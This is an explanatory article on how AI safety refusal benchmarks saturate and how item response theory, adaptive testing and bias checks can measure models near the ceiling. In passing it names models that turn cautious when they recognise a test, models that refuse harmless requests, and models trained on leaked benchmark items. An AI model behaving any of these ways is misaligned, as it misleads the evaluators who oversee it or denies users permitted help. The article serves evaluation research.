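HELM Safety, Stanford's public leaderboard, has four datasets of requests that a model ought to refuse. In the results available in June 2026, which cover 81 models, Stewart and colleagues found mean pass rates between 0.92 and 0.94 on AnthropicRedTeam, SimpleSafetyTests and the harmful prompts in XSTest, and 0.67 on HarmBench. Nearly every model passed nearly every item in the first three datasets, so the scores barely separate one model from another, which researchers call saturation.

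A mean can understate how many models have reached the ceiling. If 67 models score 98% and ten score 60%, the mean is 93%.

### Saturation depends on the models

Whether a benchmark is saturated depends on which models are being compared. HarmBench separates the models on HELM Safety well overall, but not the safest ones. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, 19 of 77 models scored between 0.95 and 1.00 on HarmBench, so those scores would help little in choosing among the 19. A benchmark that is too easy for leading models may still distinguish between weaker ones well.

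Models score close to the maximum on some benchmarks from the start. In early results for Do-Not-Answer, the share of harmful responses among six older models ranged from 0.3% for Llama-2-7B-chat to 9.1% for ChatGLM2, according to the *Do-Not-Answer* page in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Measurement Data Bank*. But when Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave the benchmark to up to 192 models and scored refusals with a classifier, there were still 802 items that some models passed and others failed.

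Sources also disagree about which benchmarks are saturated. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AIR-Bench 2024* page lists results from 66 models and marks the benchmark as saturated. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* covers 82 models, none of which scored above 0.95 on AIR-Bench 2024. Both descriptions could be right, because the best models can have similar scores well below 100%.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, tried to settle the definition. They call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable. Their index is

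S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.

Here s₁ and s₅ are the best and fifth-best scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, these scores were 99.2% and 98.2%. The standard error was 3.4 points, so R is 0.30 and S is 0.92. Akhtar and colleagues class this value of S as very high saturation.

Akhtar and colleagues found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 benchmarks. Most of the 60 test capabilities, but they include AIR-Bench 2024 and TruthfulQA. The count depends heavily on one choice in the formula. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, they replace the number of items with its square root, so MATH-500 counts as about 22 problems. With all 500, the standard error would be 0.7 points and S would be 0.14, which is low saturation. When they used the full number of items for every benchmark, the order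 of the benchmarks stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.92), but only 18% stayed in the same saturation class, out of five. The index is therefore better for comparing benchmarks than for declaring one saturated.

### The information in an item

Item response theory (IRT) can measure how much an item contributes at each level of ability. The log-likelihood of a response is ln P for a pass and ln(1 − P) for a failure. Under the two-parameter model, its slope with respect to ability is a(1 − P) for a pass and −aP for a failure. Squaring each slope and weighting it by the chance of that response gives

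P × a²(1 − P)² + (1 − P) × a²P² = a²P(1 − P).

This average is the item's information. A steep slope means that the response strongly favours some abilities over others. The standard error is again 1 divided by the square root of the total. For a model of ability 2 and items with discrimination 1.5:

| Item difficulty | Chance of passing | Information per item | Standard error with 100 such items |
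|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 99.8% | 0.0055 | 1.34 |
| −1 | 98.9% | 0.024 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 95.3% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 0.56 | 0.13 |

One item of difficulty 2 provides as much information about this model as about 100 items of difficulty −2.

Near the ceiling P is almost 1, so the total information is roughly a² times the expected number of failures, and a long list of passes adds almost no information. This bears on the claim in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that IRT can distinguish models whose scores look alike. As evidence, the paper reports that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, a dataset of 1,000 items, but that the estimated abilities of those 67 ranged from 1.19 to 6.06.

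The paper's example compares scores of 0.957 and 0.999. On 1,000 items these are 43 failures and one, so the raw scores already separate the two models. The ability scale mainly spreads out scores near the top of the range. With a discrimination of 1.5, halving the failures raises ability by about 0.46, whether they fall from 40 to 20 or from two to one. The standard error of the ability estimate is about 0.1 for a model with 40 expected failures, but 0.5 with two and 0.7 with one. The difference between 40 and 20 failures is therefore probably real, while the difference between two and one could easily be chance.

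A model with no failures has no finite maximum likelihood estimate of ability, because a higher ability always fits its responses better. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SORRY-Bench* page covers 31 models and 7,200 responses that people labelled as refusing or complying. Eight of the models had the same score on every item, so their ability estimates are unbounded. The page marks the benchmark as saturated, but the number of responses also matters. With 450 prompts in up to 19 conditions, such as slang or role play, 7,200 responses cover only a small part of the possible combinations of model, prompt and condition, and a model with few labelled responses can easily get the same score on all of them.

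### Plotting items and models together

Because difficulty and ability share a scale, an analyst can plot items and models side by side. Psychometricians call this a Wright map. Here is one in table form, for 20 models and 100 items with discrimination 1.5:

| Position on the scale | Models with this ability | Items with this difficulty | Expected score at this ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 99% |
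| 1 | 5 | 0 | 94% |
| 0 | 6 | 20 | 81% |
| −1 | 5 | 40 | 56% |
| −2 | 2 | 40 | 28% |

The map shows that seven models already have abilities above the difficulty of every item, even though the average score of 75% seems to leave plenty of room for improvement. The standard error of an ability estimate is 0.19 for a model at 0, but 0.29 at 1 and 0.56 at 2. If next year's models have abilities between 1 and 3, the benchmark will hardly separate them.

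The map also shows where new items would help. Another 100 items of difficulty −1 would double the benchmark's length but reduce the standard error at ability 2 only from 0.56 to 0.42. Adding 20 items of difficulty 2 instead would reduce it to 0.26.

The positions of the hardest items are less certain than they appear on the map, because few models pass them. An analyst should therefore check whether an item that seems hard is also a good one. In the Do-Not-Answer data, five of six models "failed" a request to explain sexual fetishes in detail, but GPT-4's answer read like an encyclopaedia entry. This item may be hard only because its scoring rule is too strict.

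### Four causes of a high score

A benchmark can become saturated because models have become safer, but also because they refuse everything, because they saw the items in training, or because the judge is lenient. (A model that recognises the test and turns cautious would look like the first case.) These causes leave different traces:

| Cause | Trace in the item difficulties | Better evidence |
|---|---|---|
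| Safer behaviour | none: abilities rise and the items keep their order | models also pass new items on the same subjects |
| Blanket refusal | none, for the same reason | models refuse harmless requests as well |
| Items seen in training | old items become easier than similar new ones | the gap appears only in models trained after publication |
| Lenient judge | even the least safe models pass some items | people relabel a sample of responses |

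Difficulty estimates can help explain a benchmark's saturation only when the cause affects some items more than others. If every item becomes easier by the same amount, safer models would explain the responses equally well.

Refusal benchmarks can't separate safer behaviour from blanket refusal because they score both the same. In one Do-Not-Answer prompt, someone caught driving under the influence wants to avoid a conviction. GPT-4 declined to help break the law but suggested hiring a lawyer and checking whether the arrest was lawful. Llama-2 declined to advise on avoiding a conviction and told the user to seek legal counsel. The benchmark counts both responses as safe. Harmless prompts, such as those in OR-Bench-Hard, are needed to tell caution from good judgement.

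Testers can more easily detect whether a model was trained on a benchmark's items if they have fresh items to compare. Suppose the benchmark's hardest prompts and a set of new, unpublished prompts both have difficulty 1, estimated from the responses of models released before the benchmark was published. A later model passes 50% of the new prompts and 95% of the old ones. With discrimination 1.5, its estimated ability is 1 on the new prompts and about 3 on the old, which suggests that training on the old prompts, or on close copies, raised its score. The comparison works only if the two sets are alike in subject and style.

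It is unclear whether keeping items private prevents this problem. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Benchmarks with known faults, including leaked items, were more often saturated. They were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9 for the others, so the faults may not be the reason.

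A lenient judge can produce a floor in an item's pass rate, meaning a minimum that even the least safe models reach. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that adding a floor improved their statistical model's fit only on HarmBench, and they suggest judge leniency as a plausible reason. Weak models that misunderstand requests would produce the same floor, so human labels are still needed to distinguish the two causes.

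### Differences hidden by the ceiling

Saturated items also hide differential item functioning (DIF). Suppose an item is one unit harder for developer B's models than for developer A's, and that all the models have ability 2:

| Difficulty for A | Difficulty for B | A's pass rate | B's pass rate | Models needed per developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 50% | 18% | about 30 |
| −2 | −1 | 99.8% | 98.9% | about 1,440 |

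The last column gives the approximate number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level. The bias is the same size in both rows, but no developer has enough models to detect it in the second. An ability band in which every model passes adds no evidence to the Mantel-Haenszel test.

A saturated benchmark with no flagged items has therefore not passed a test of invariance. The lack of flags can also mislead an analyst choosing anchor items, because a prompt that every model passes in every language looks stable even if translation has made it one unit harder.

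A benchmark can be saturated in one language but not in another. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B had a perfect score on the English HarmBench prompts but not on the translated ones. In the example above, if translation raised an item's difficulty from −2 to 0, a model of ability 2 would still pass 95% of the time, but the item would provide 18 times as much information. The extra information is useful only if the translation is sound, because a mistranslated item may separate models by something other than safety. Multilingual benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' collection were less often saturated than English ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, so this is weak evidence that using more languages delays saturation.

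A change in scoring can have the same effect. If Stewart and colleagues had required less than full marks from both AI judges, scores on the three easy datasets would have been even closer to 100%. At the opposite extreme, the ForbiddenQuestions scorer in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison rated nearly every response unsafe, which hides differences between models as effectively as a ceiling effect does.

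### Short and adaptive tests

If most items provide little information, a tester can leave them out. A fixed short test gives every model the same selected items. An adaptive test chooses each item according to the model's previous responses:

1. Start with an ability estimate of 0.
2. Send the item that provides the most information at the current estimate.
3. Judge the response and update the estimate.
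4. Repeat until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out.

For example, suppose the items have discrimination 1.5 and the prior on ability is standard normal. A model that passes an item of difficulty 0 gets an ability estimate of 0.49. The tester next gives it an item of difficulty 0.5, and if the model passes, its estimate rises to 0.87. If it then fails an item of difficulty 0.9, its estimate falls to 0.58.

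*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* tested this method on six benchmarks, each time using ten held-out models. The table compares rankings from a short test with rankings from the full benchmark. For the first five benchmarks, the test length shown is the shortest tried at which the adaptive method reached a rank correlation of 0.90.

| Benchmark | Full length | Short test | Adaptive items | Random items |
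|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

The savings on AIR-Bench are large, but part of them comes from repetition in the benchmark. With 38 items, random selection did almost as well as adaptive selection, reaching 0.93 compared with 0.94. On SafetyBench, adaptive selection did worse than random. The researchers held out ten of the 29 models they had for that benchmark, which left 19 to calibrate more than 11,000 items. With so few models, many of the items that looked most discriminating probably did so by chance.

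Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who had many more models, found that about ten adaptively chosen items estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The rankings correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, at 1% to 3% of the cost. With 25 items, the reduction in error shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random selection estimated scores as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. Adaptive testing is therefore most valuable when each response is expensive, for instance because people judge it. If a tester can use 50 items, a random sample is often good enough and much simpler.

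A large stock of items also helps adaptive tests. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, simulated adaptive tests of 200 artificial test-takers on AIR-Bench. With 5,236 items to choose from, the tests reached a reliability of 0.95, where 1 means no measurement error, after 31 items. With a much smaller stock, they did not reach that reliability within the same item budget.

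Neither kind of short test can fix a saturated benchmark. Selecting the best items lets a tester approximate the full benchmark's result with fewer items, but the short version can't distinguish two models that the full benchmark can't.

### Models beyond the calibrated range

Adaptive tests are particularly weak at measuring models that are safer than any in the calibration pool. Suppose the hardest items have difficulty 2 and discrimination 1.5, and the tester sends ten of them. A model of ability 4 passes all ten 62% of the time, and a model of ability 5 does so 90% of the time. With a standard normal prior, either model would get an estimate of 2.9 after passing all ten, because the prior pulls the estimate down and no harder items are available to correct it.

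The accuracy figures for short tests do not cover this situation. Both studies of real models held out models at random, so the held-out models came from the same period as the calibration pool. Truong and colleagues' simulation drew abilities from the same standard normal distribution that the calibration assumed. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues both warn that item parameters describe a particular pool of models.

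*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested prediction forward in time for science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers took items that the three best models of one half-year had all solved, and looked only at newer models' correct solutions to them. An AI judge compared these with earlier models' solutions to predict the newer models' ability on harder items. The squared error, averaged over 16 newer models, was 0.26, less than a fifth of the error from a simple baseline. That baseline was easy to beat because it predicted that every new model would have the average ability of the previous half-year's models, with no allowance for progress.

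The method was less dependable over a longer history. In mathematics and science, it failed to beat the baseline in four of ten tests. In early 2025 it underestimated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It may transfer poorly to safety benchmarks, because a judge has far less to compare in a one-line refusal than in a worked solution.

### Predicting difficulty from the prompt

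Measuring a new item's difficulty normally requires responses from many models. Truong and colleagues instead estimate it from the item's text. They call this amortised calibration because they train the predictor once and reuse it for all future items. A language model, Llama-3-8B, converts the prompt and a short description of its dataset into a list of 4,096 numbers, and a linear formula converts that list into a difficulty. They fitted the formula to the responses of 172 models to about 217,000 questions from 22 datasets, mostly capability tests but also AIR-Bench.

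They judged the predicted difficulties by how well these explained responses. With difficulties estimated in the usual way, the one-parameter model ranked a passed response above a failed one 83% of the time in held-out data. It did about as well with predicted difficulties, and the result held when a different language model converted the prompts. This is good evidence that much of a prompt's difficulty can be predicted from its text. It is weaker evidence about any single item, because the measure depends only on ranking. The formula could place every hard item too low on the scale and still rank most responses correctly.

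Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty, with a higher reward the closer a question's predicted difficulty came to the target. For each new request, they generated 64 questions and kept the one with the closest predicted difficulty. The average gap between predicted and target difficulty was 0.15. This shows that the generator can produce questions that the predictor rates close to the target, but not that real models find them as hard as intended. A generator trained this way may learn to exploit the predictor's mistakes.

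A test with real models was somewhat reassuring. The researchers generated two sets of 1,000 AIR-Bench questions and gave them to 35 models along with the original questions. For the eight models kept out of calibration, abilities on the generated questions correlated at about 0.81 with abilities on the originals. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.25 to 0.96. The test also didn't check whether the generated questions were as difficult as intended.

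Saturated safety benchmarks pose a harder problem, because new items must be more difficult than nearly all the existing ones. The predictor has few such examples to learn from and must extrapolate. It may also learn that borderline requests are difficult, since many models answer them, and then steer the generator towards requests that models are right to answer. For now, predicted difficulty is a reasonable way to sort drafts before testing. Reviewers still have to check that each request breaks the policy, and only responses from current models can confirm that an item is hard enough to distinguish between them.

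## What can be done when a benchmark fails the test?

A benchmark maker who finds items with differential item functioning (DIF) needs to know whether they affect the comparisons people want to make. Biases in individual items may cancel out in the total score, or they may add up enough to change which of two models ranks higher.

### From biased items to a biased total

Suppose a benchmark has 50 items, all with discrimination 1.5 and difficulty 0. Developer A's model has ability 1.0 and developer B's has ability 1.2, so B's model is the safer one. Now suppose that five of the items are two units harder or easier for B's models than for A's. The expected scores are:

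| Items that shift for B | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.8% | 85.8% |
| Five harder | 81.8% | 79.5% |
| Three harder, two easier | 81.8% | 82.6% |

When all five items are harder for B, they reverse the order, even though they make up only a tenth of the benchmark. When the shifts go in both directions, they partly cancel, and B's model stays narrowly ahead. Each harder item lowers the model's score by 0.63 of a point, but each easier one raises it by only 0.13, because the model already passes most items. Opposite biases therefore cancel poorly on a benchmark close to saturation.

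With 50 items, chance alone would reverse the ranking of two models this close in nearly three comparisons out of ten. A longer benchmark reduces chance error but not the bias, so with 5,000 items, 500 of them harder for B, the safer model would almost always rank second.

*Raju's Differential Functioning of Items and Tests (DFIT)* (Oshima and Morris, 2008) describes a way to measure how item-level differences between groups affect the total score. At each ability θ, the analyst subtracts one group's expected total score from the other's to get a gap, D(θ). Differential test functioning is the average of D(θ)² over the abilities in the focal group. To find an item's contribution, the analyst multiplies the item's own gap by D(θ) at each ability and averages the products over the same group. The items' contributions add up to the differential test functioning.

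Flagged items can bias the total in opposite directions and partly cancel out, so removing one can make the total more biased. For example, with three harder items and two easier ones, B's model loses 1.61 points out of 50. If the analyst removes one of the easier items, the loss grows to 1.75.

*DIF matters* (Tennant and Pallant, 2007) proposes a simpler check. The analyst estimates each test-taker's ability from all the items and again from only the unbiased ones, and ignores the DIF if the two estimates differ by less than 0.5 logits (units of log-odds). Tennant and Pallant simulated 400 people taking tests in which two items favoured men. The estimates differed by more than 0.5 logits for 0.75% of people when the test had 20 items, 4% when it had ten, and 39.4% when it had five. When one item favoured men and the other favoured women by the same amount, nobody's estimates differed by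 more than 0.5 logits.

That limit is too loose for ranking similar models. In the example with five harder items, B's estimated ability falls from 1.20 to 0.91, a change of 0.44 logits. This change counts as trivial under the rule, although it reverses the models' order. A benchmark maker should instead compare the bias with the gaps between the models on the leaderboard.

### Four remedies

| Remedy | What the analyst does | What it assumes |
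|---|---|---|
| Dropping items | removes flagged items from every model's score | the flags are correct, and the remaining items still cover the construct |
| Partial invariance | gives each group its own parameters for the flagged items | the anchor items work the same way in every group, and each group has enough models |
| Alignment | lets every item differ between groups, and favours solutions with few large differences | most items differ very little |
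| Separate scores | reports one score for each kind of content | each part measures one trait and has no serious DIF of its own |

Under partial invariance, the analyst keeps the flagged items but lets their parameters differ between groups. *Racial Comparability in Authoritarianism Scales* (2026) describes full scalar invariance as often unrealistic in surveys and explains that equal parameters on the anchors are enough to compare group averages. In the running example, the five items would have difficulty 2 for B's models and 0 for A's, and the analyst would recover B's ability of 1.2. The flagged items then help to rank models within each developer but don't help to compare the developers' averages. The raw percentages stay biased, so the benchmark maker has to publish ability estimates instead.

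Partial invariance treats small differences as exactly zero and leaves large ones completely free, as *Approximate Measurement Invariance* explains. Approximate methods such as alignment tolerate small differences everywhere. Suppose an analyst calibrates five items separately for each developer, setting each developer's average ability to 0, and the items come out harder for B by 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and 2.5. Some of this may be because B's models are less safe on average. For each possible gap in average safety, alignment subtracts the gap from the five differences and adds up the square roots of what remains, ignoring signs:

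| Assumed gap in average safety | What remains for each item | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.1, 0, 0, 0.1, 2.0 | 2.05 |
| 0.9 (the plain average) | −0.5, −0.4, −0.4, −0.3, 1.6 | 3.78 |

Alignment selects the gap with the smaller sum, so it estimates a gap of about 0.5 and attributes the rest to the last item. (The full method treats discriminations in the same way.) If three of the five items had shifted by two units, it would have estimated a gap of about 2.5 and treated the two fair items as biased. Zhang and colleagues' rule for choosing anchors failed in the same way when half of the prompts were biased in one direction.

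The choice between 0.5 and 0.9 depends on why B scores worse on the last item. If a judge misreads B's style of refusal on that item, the gap is 0.5. If the item represents a kind of harm that B's models really handle badly, 0.9 is the better answer, because leaving the item out makes B look safer than it is. No statistical method can settle this, because the responses are the same in both cases.

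Adjusting the scores sometimes makes little difference. In *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach*, Bratt compared plain averages of social and political trust in 39 countries with scores adjusted for approximate invariance, and found the two practically indistinguishable at country level. This may not hold for safety benchmarks, because the study had 546,954 respondents and the gaps between leading models may be much smaller than those between countries.

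Separate scores suit benchmarks that mix several traits. *A different view on DIF* (2010) attributes DIF to clusters of items that measure different abilities, where the relation between those abilities differs across groups. HarmBench seems to fit this explanation, since most of the flags between OpenAI and Anthropic disappeared when Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each kind of request. However, a leaderboard with three scores has no single winner unless someone decides how much each score should count.

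### When the flagged items are real content

Dropping items is the easiest remedy and the easiest to misuse. In the earlier example, the benchmark mixes direct requests with copyright requests, and both developers' models score 75%. A's model does better on direct requests and B's does better on copyright requests. If the analyst drops the copyright requests because they show DIF, A's model leads by ten points. The analyst has decided that copyright is not part of safety, although dropping the items looks like a technical correction.

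Large-scale evidence from school testing shows that this is a real danger. In *Finding Words Associated with DIF*, Maeda and Lu (2025) used 42,180 mathematics and English items written for American state tests to train a language model to predict each item's DIF from its text. They did this for eight pairs of groups, then estimated how much each word contributed to the prediction. The model explained 32% of the variation in DIF between girls and boys, and 4% to 20% for the other pairs.

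Many of the influential words described the subject being tested. "Narrator", "summarize" and "evidence" were associated with items that favoured girls, and "growth", "decay" and "rounded" with items that favoured boys. Maeda and Lu suggest that girls may write better than boys with the same total score. Writing items would then show DIF because they are a minority of the test, even though the test is supposed to include writing. Maeda and Lu conclude that most of the words reflect intended content, and that testers should not remove flagged items automatically.

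The evidence for that conclusion is suggestive, since it rests on the researchers' reading of short word lists, some of which include words that are probably noise, such as "a" and "two". Some names, including "John" and "Karen", tended to favour White students, which is harder to defend as intended content. The item writers had also followed fairness guidelines meant to keep out irrelevant obstacles. Safety prompts rarely get such a review, so a larger share of flagged prompts may have real faults.

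Evaluators should read each flagged item before deciding what to do with it. The Bengali mistranslation of the hot-wiring prompt, for example, needs correcting. A prompt that is clear, correctly scored and within the policy should stay, even if one developer's models do unusually badly on it.

### Replacing items without losing the scale

Benchmark makers also change their tests when old items become saturated. A score of 80% on the new version may mean something different from 80% on the old one. Linking puts scores from both versions on one scale, usually by using items that appear in both.

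Suppose the shared items had an average difficulty of 0.2 when the maker calibrated them on last year's models. The maker calibrates the new version on this year's models, again setting average ability to 0, and the same items now average −1.0. If the items themselves have not changed, this year's models are 1.2 units safer on average. Adding 1.2 to every ability and difficulty in the new calibration puts them on the old scale, so a new item of difficulty 0.5 becomes 1.7. (If the spread of the difficulties has changed too, the maker first multiplies by the ratio of the spreads.)

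This method fails if the shared items have leaked into training data. Suppose leaked items look 0.6 units easier than they should, so their average difficulty is −1.6. The maker then adds 1.8 instead of 1.2, and every model tested this year appears 0.6 units safer than it is, including models that never saw the items.

*The impact of cheating on IRT equating* (Jurich, 2011) measured this effect in simulated examinations with 100 items, 20 of them shared. When half of the test-takers knew all the shared items in advance, average scores came out 15 to 19 points too high, depending on the linking method. When a tenth of them knew a quarter of the shared items, the error was about one point or less. Excluding the shared items from the score reduced the worst-case error only to 11 to 16 points. *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating* (Jurich, DeMars and Goodman,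 2012) confirms that the inflation affects the whole group that takes the compromised version. The worst case is plausible for language models, since many developers may train on the same published prompts.

If only some of the shared items have leaked, the leaked ones will look unusually easy compared with the rest, and the maker can drop them. But Li (2012), in *Examining the Impact of Drifted Polytomous Anchor Items*, warns that removing items whose parameters have drifted can leave a set of shared items that no longer resembles the test. If all of the shared items have leaked equally, the maker cannot distinguish the leak from real progress using the responses alone.

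A safer option is to link versions through shared models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses models to link sets of items, which is practical because a model, unlike a person, can answer every item. A benchmark maker could keep several open-weight models released before the first version was published, run them on each new version, and use their known abilities to place the new items on the same scale. Their weights do not change, so they cannot learn leaked prompts. But the link works only if these models pass some of the new items, and old models may fail nearly all the prompts that are hard enough for current ones.

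A large jump in difficulty also makes it harder to link test versions using small samples. One study, summarised in NCME's *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), linked versions with 50 or fewer test-takers, using information from outside the samples to stabilise the results. The outside information made the link less accurate for a version much harder than its reference. Replacing items gradually, while some of the old ones still distinguish between models, avoids such a jump.

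### A procedure for benchmark makers

1. Define the construct and the policy. State whether the score covers refusal, over-refusal, truthfulness or something else, and give the policy a version number.
2. Publish every model's response to every item, with the model version and settings, or give researchers controlled access where the responses are dangerous. A shared format helps others to pool results; *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) cites one called Every Eval Ever.
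3. Fix the judge and report it. Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend giving the judge's version, settings, instructions, scale, threshold, policy text, examples and calibration evidence, and the rule for combining its verdicts.
4. Check the dimensions. If the items measure several traits, score them separately before testing for DIF.
5. Choose the anchors, preferably from items that reviewers have judged equivalent before seeing any results.
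6. Test for DIF, reporting the size of each shift with its uncertainty as well as its significance. Read the flagged items and calculate their effect on the total.
7. State which comparisons the results permit. For example, the scores might support ranking models in English under version 2 of the policy, but not comparing English with Javanese.

A benchmark's judge needs checking again after publication. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that upgrading a judge to a newer version from the same family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring the same 20 essays caught four of the five shifts the study found. Maintainers of a safety benchmark could keep a similar set of responses and rescore them on a schedule.

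A team with 30 models can define the construct, publish the responses and fix the judge as well as anyone, because these steps don't depend on the number of models. It can also choose anchors by expert review, but its check on dimensions will be rough. If two sections of the benchmark correlate at 0.80 across 30 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.90. The team can therefore compare a few planned sections but should not search for unknown traits among hundreds of items.

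Its DIF tests can detect only large shifts. With 15 models from each of two developers, an item of discrimination 1.5 must be at least 0.95 units harder for one developer's models for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, even if each model has a 50% chance of passing. After a Bonferroni correction for 400 items, the shift must be about 1.9 units. Shifts between two languages are easier to detect because all 30 models answer in both, which lowers the thresholds to about 0.7 and 1.3 units. Oshima and Morris recommend more than 200 test-takers in each group for the one-parameter model and more than 500 for the two-parameter model.

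The team could add public results for the same items, such as those Fonseca Rivera and colleagues released for up to 192 models, if the judge, policy and settings match. Without such results, the team can use DIF tests to decide which prompts to read, but not to certify that the benchmark is invariant. If it finds no DIF, it should report the smallest shift it could have detected.
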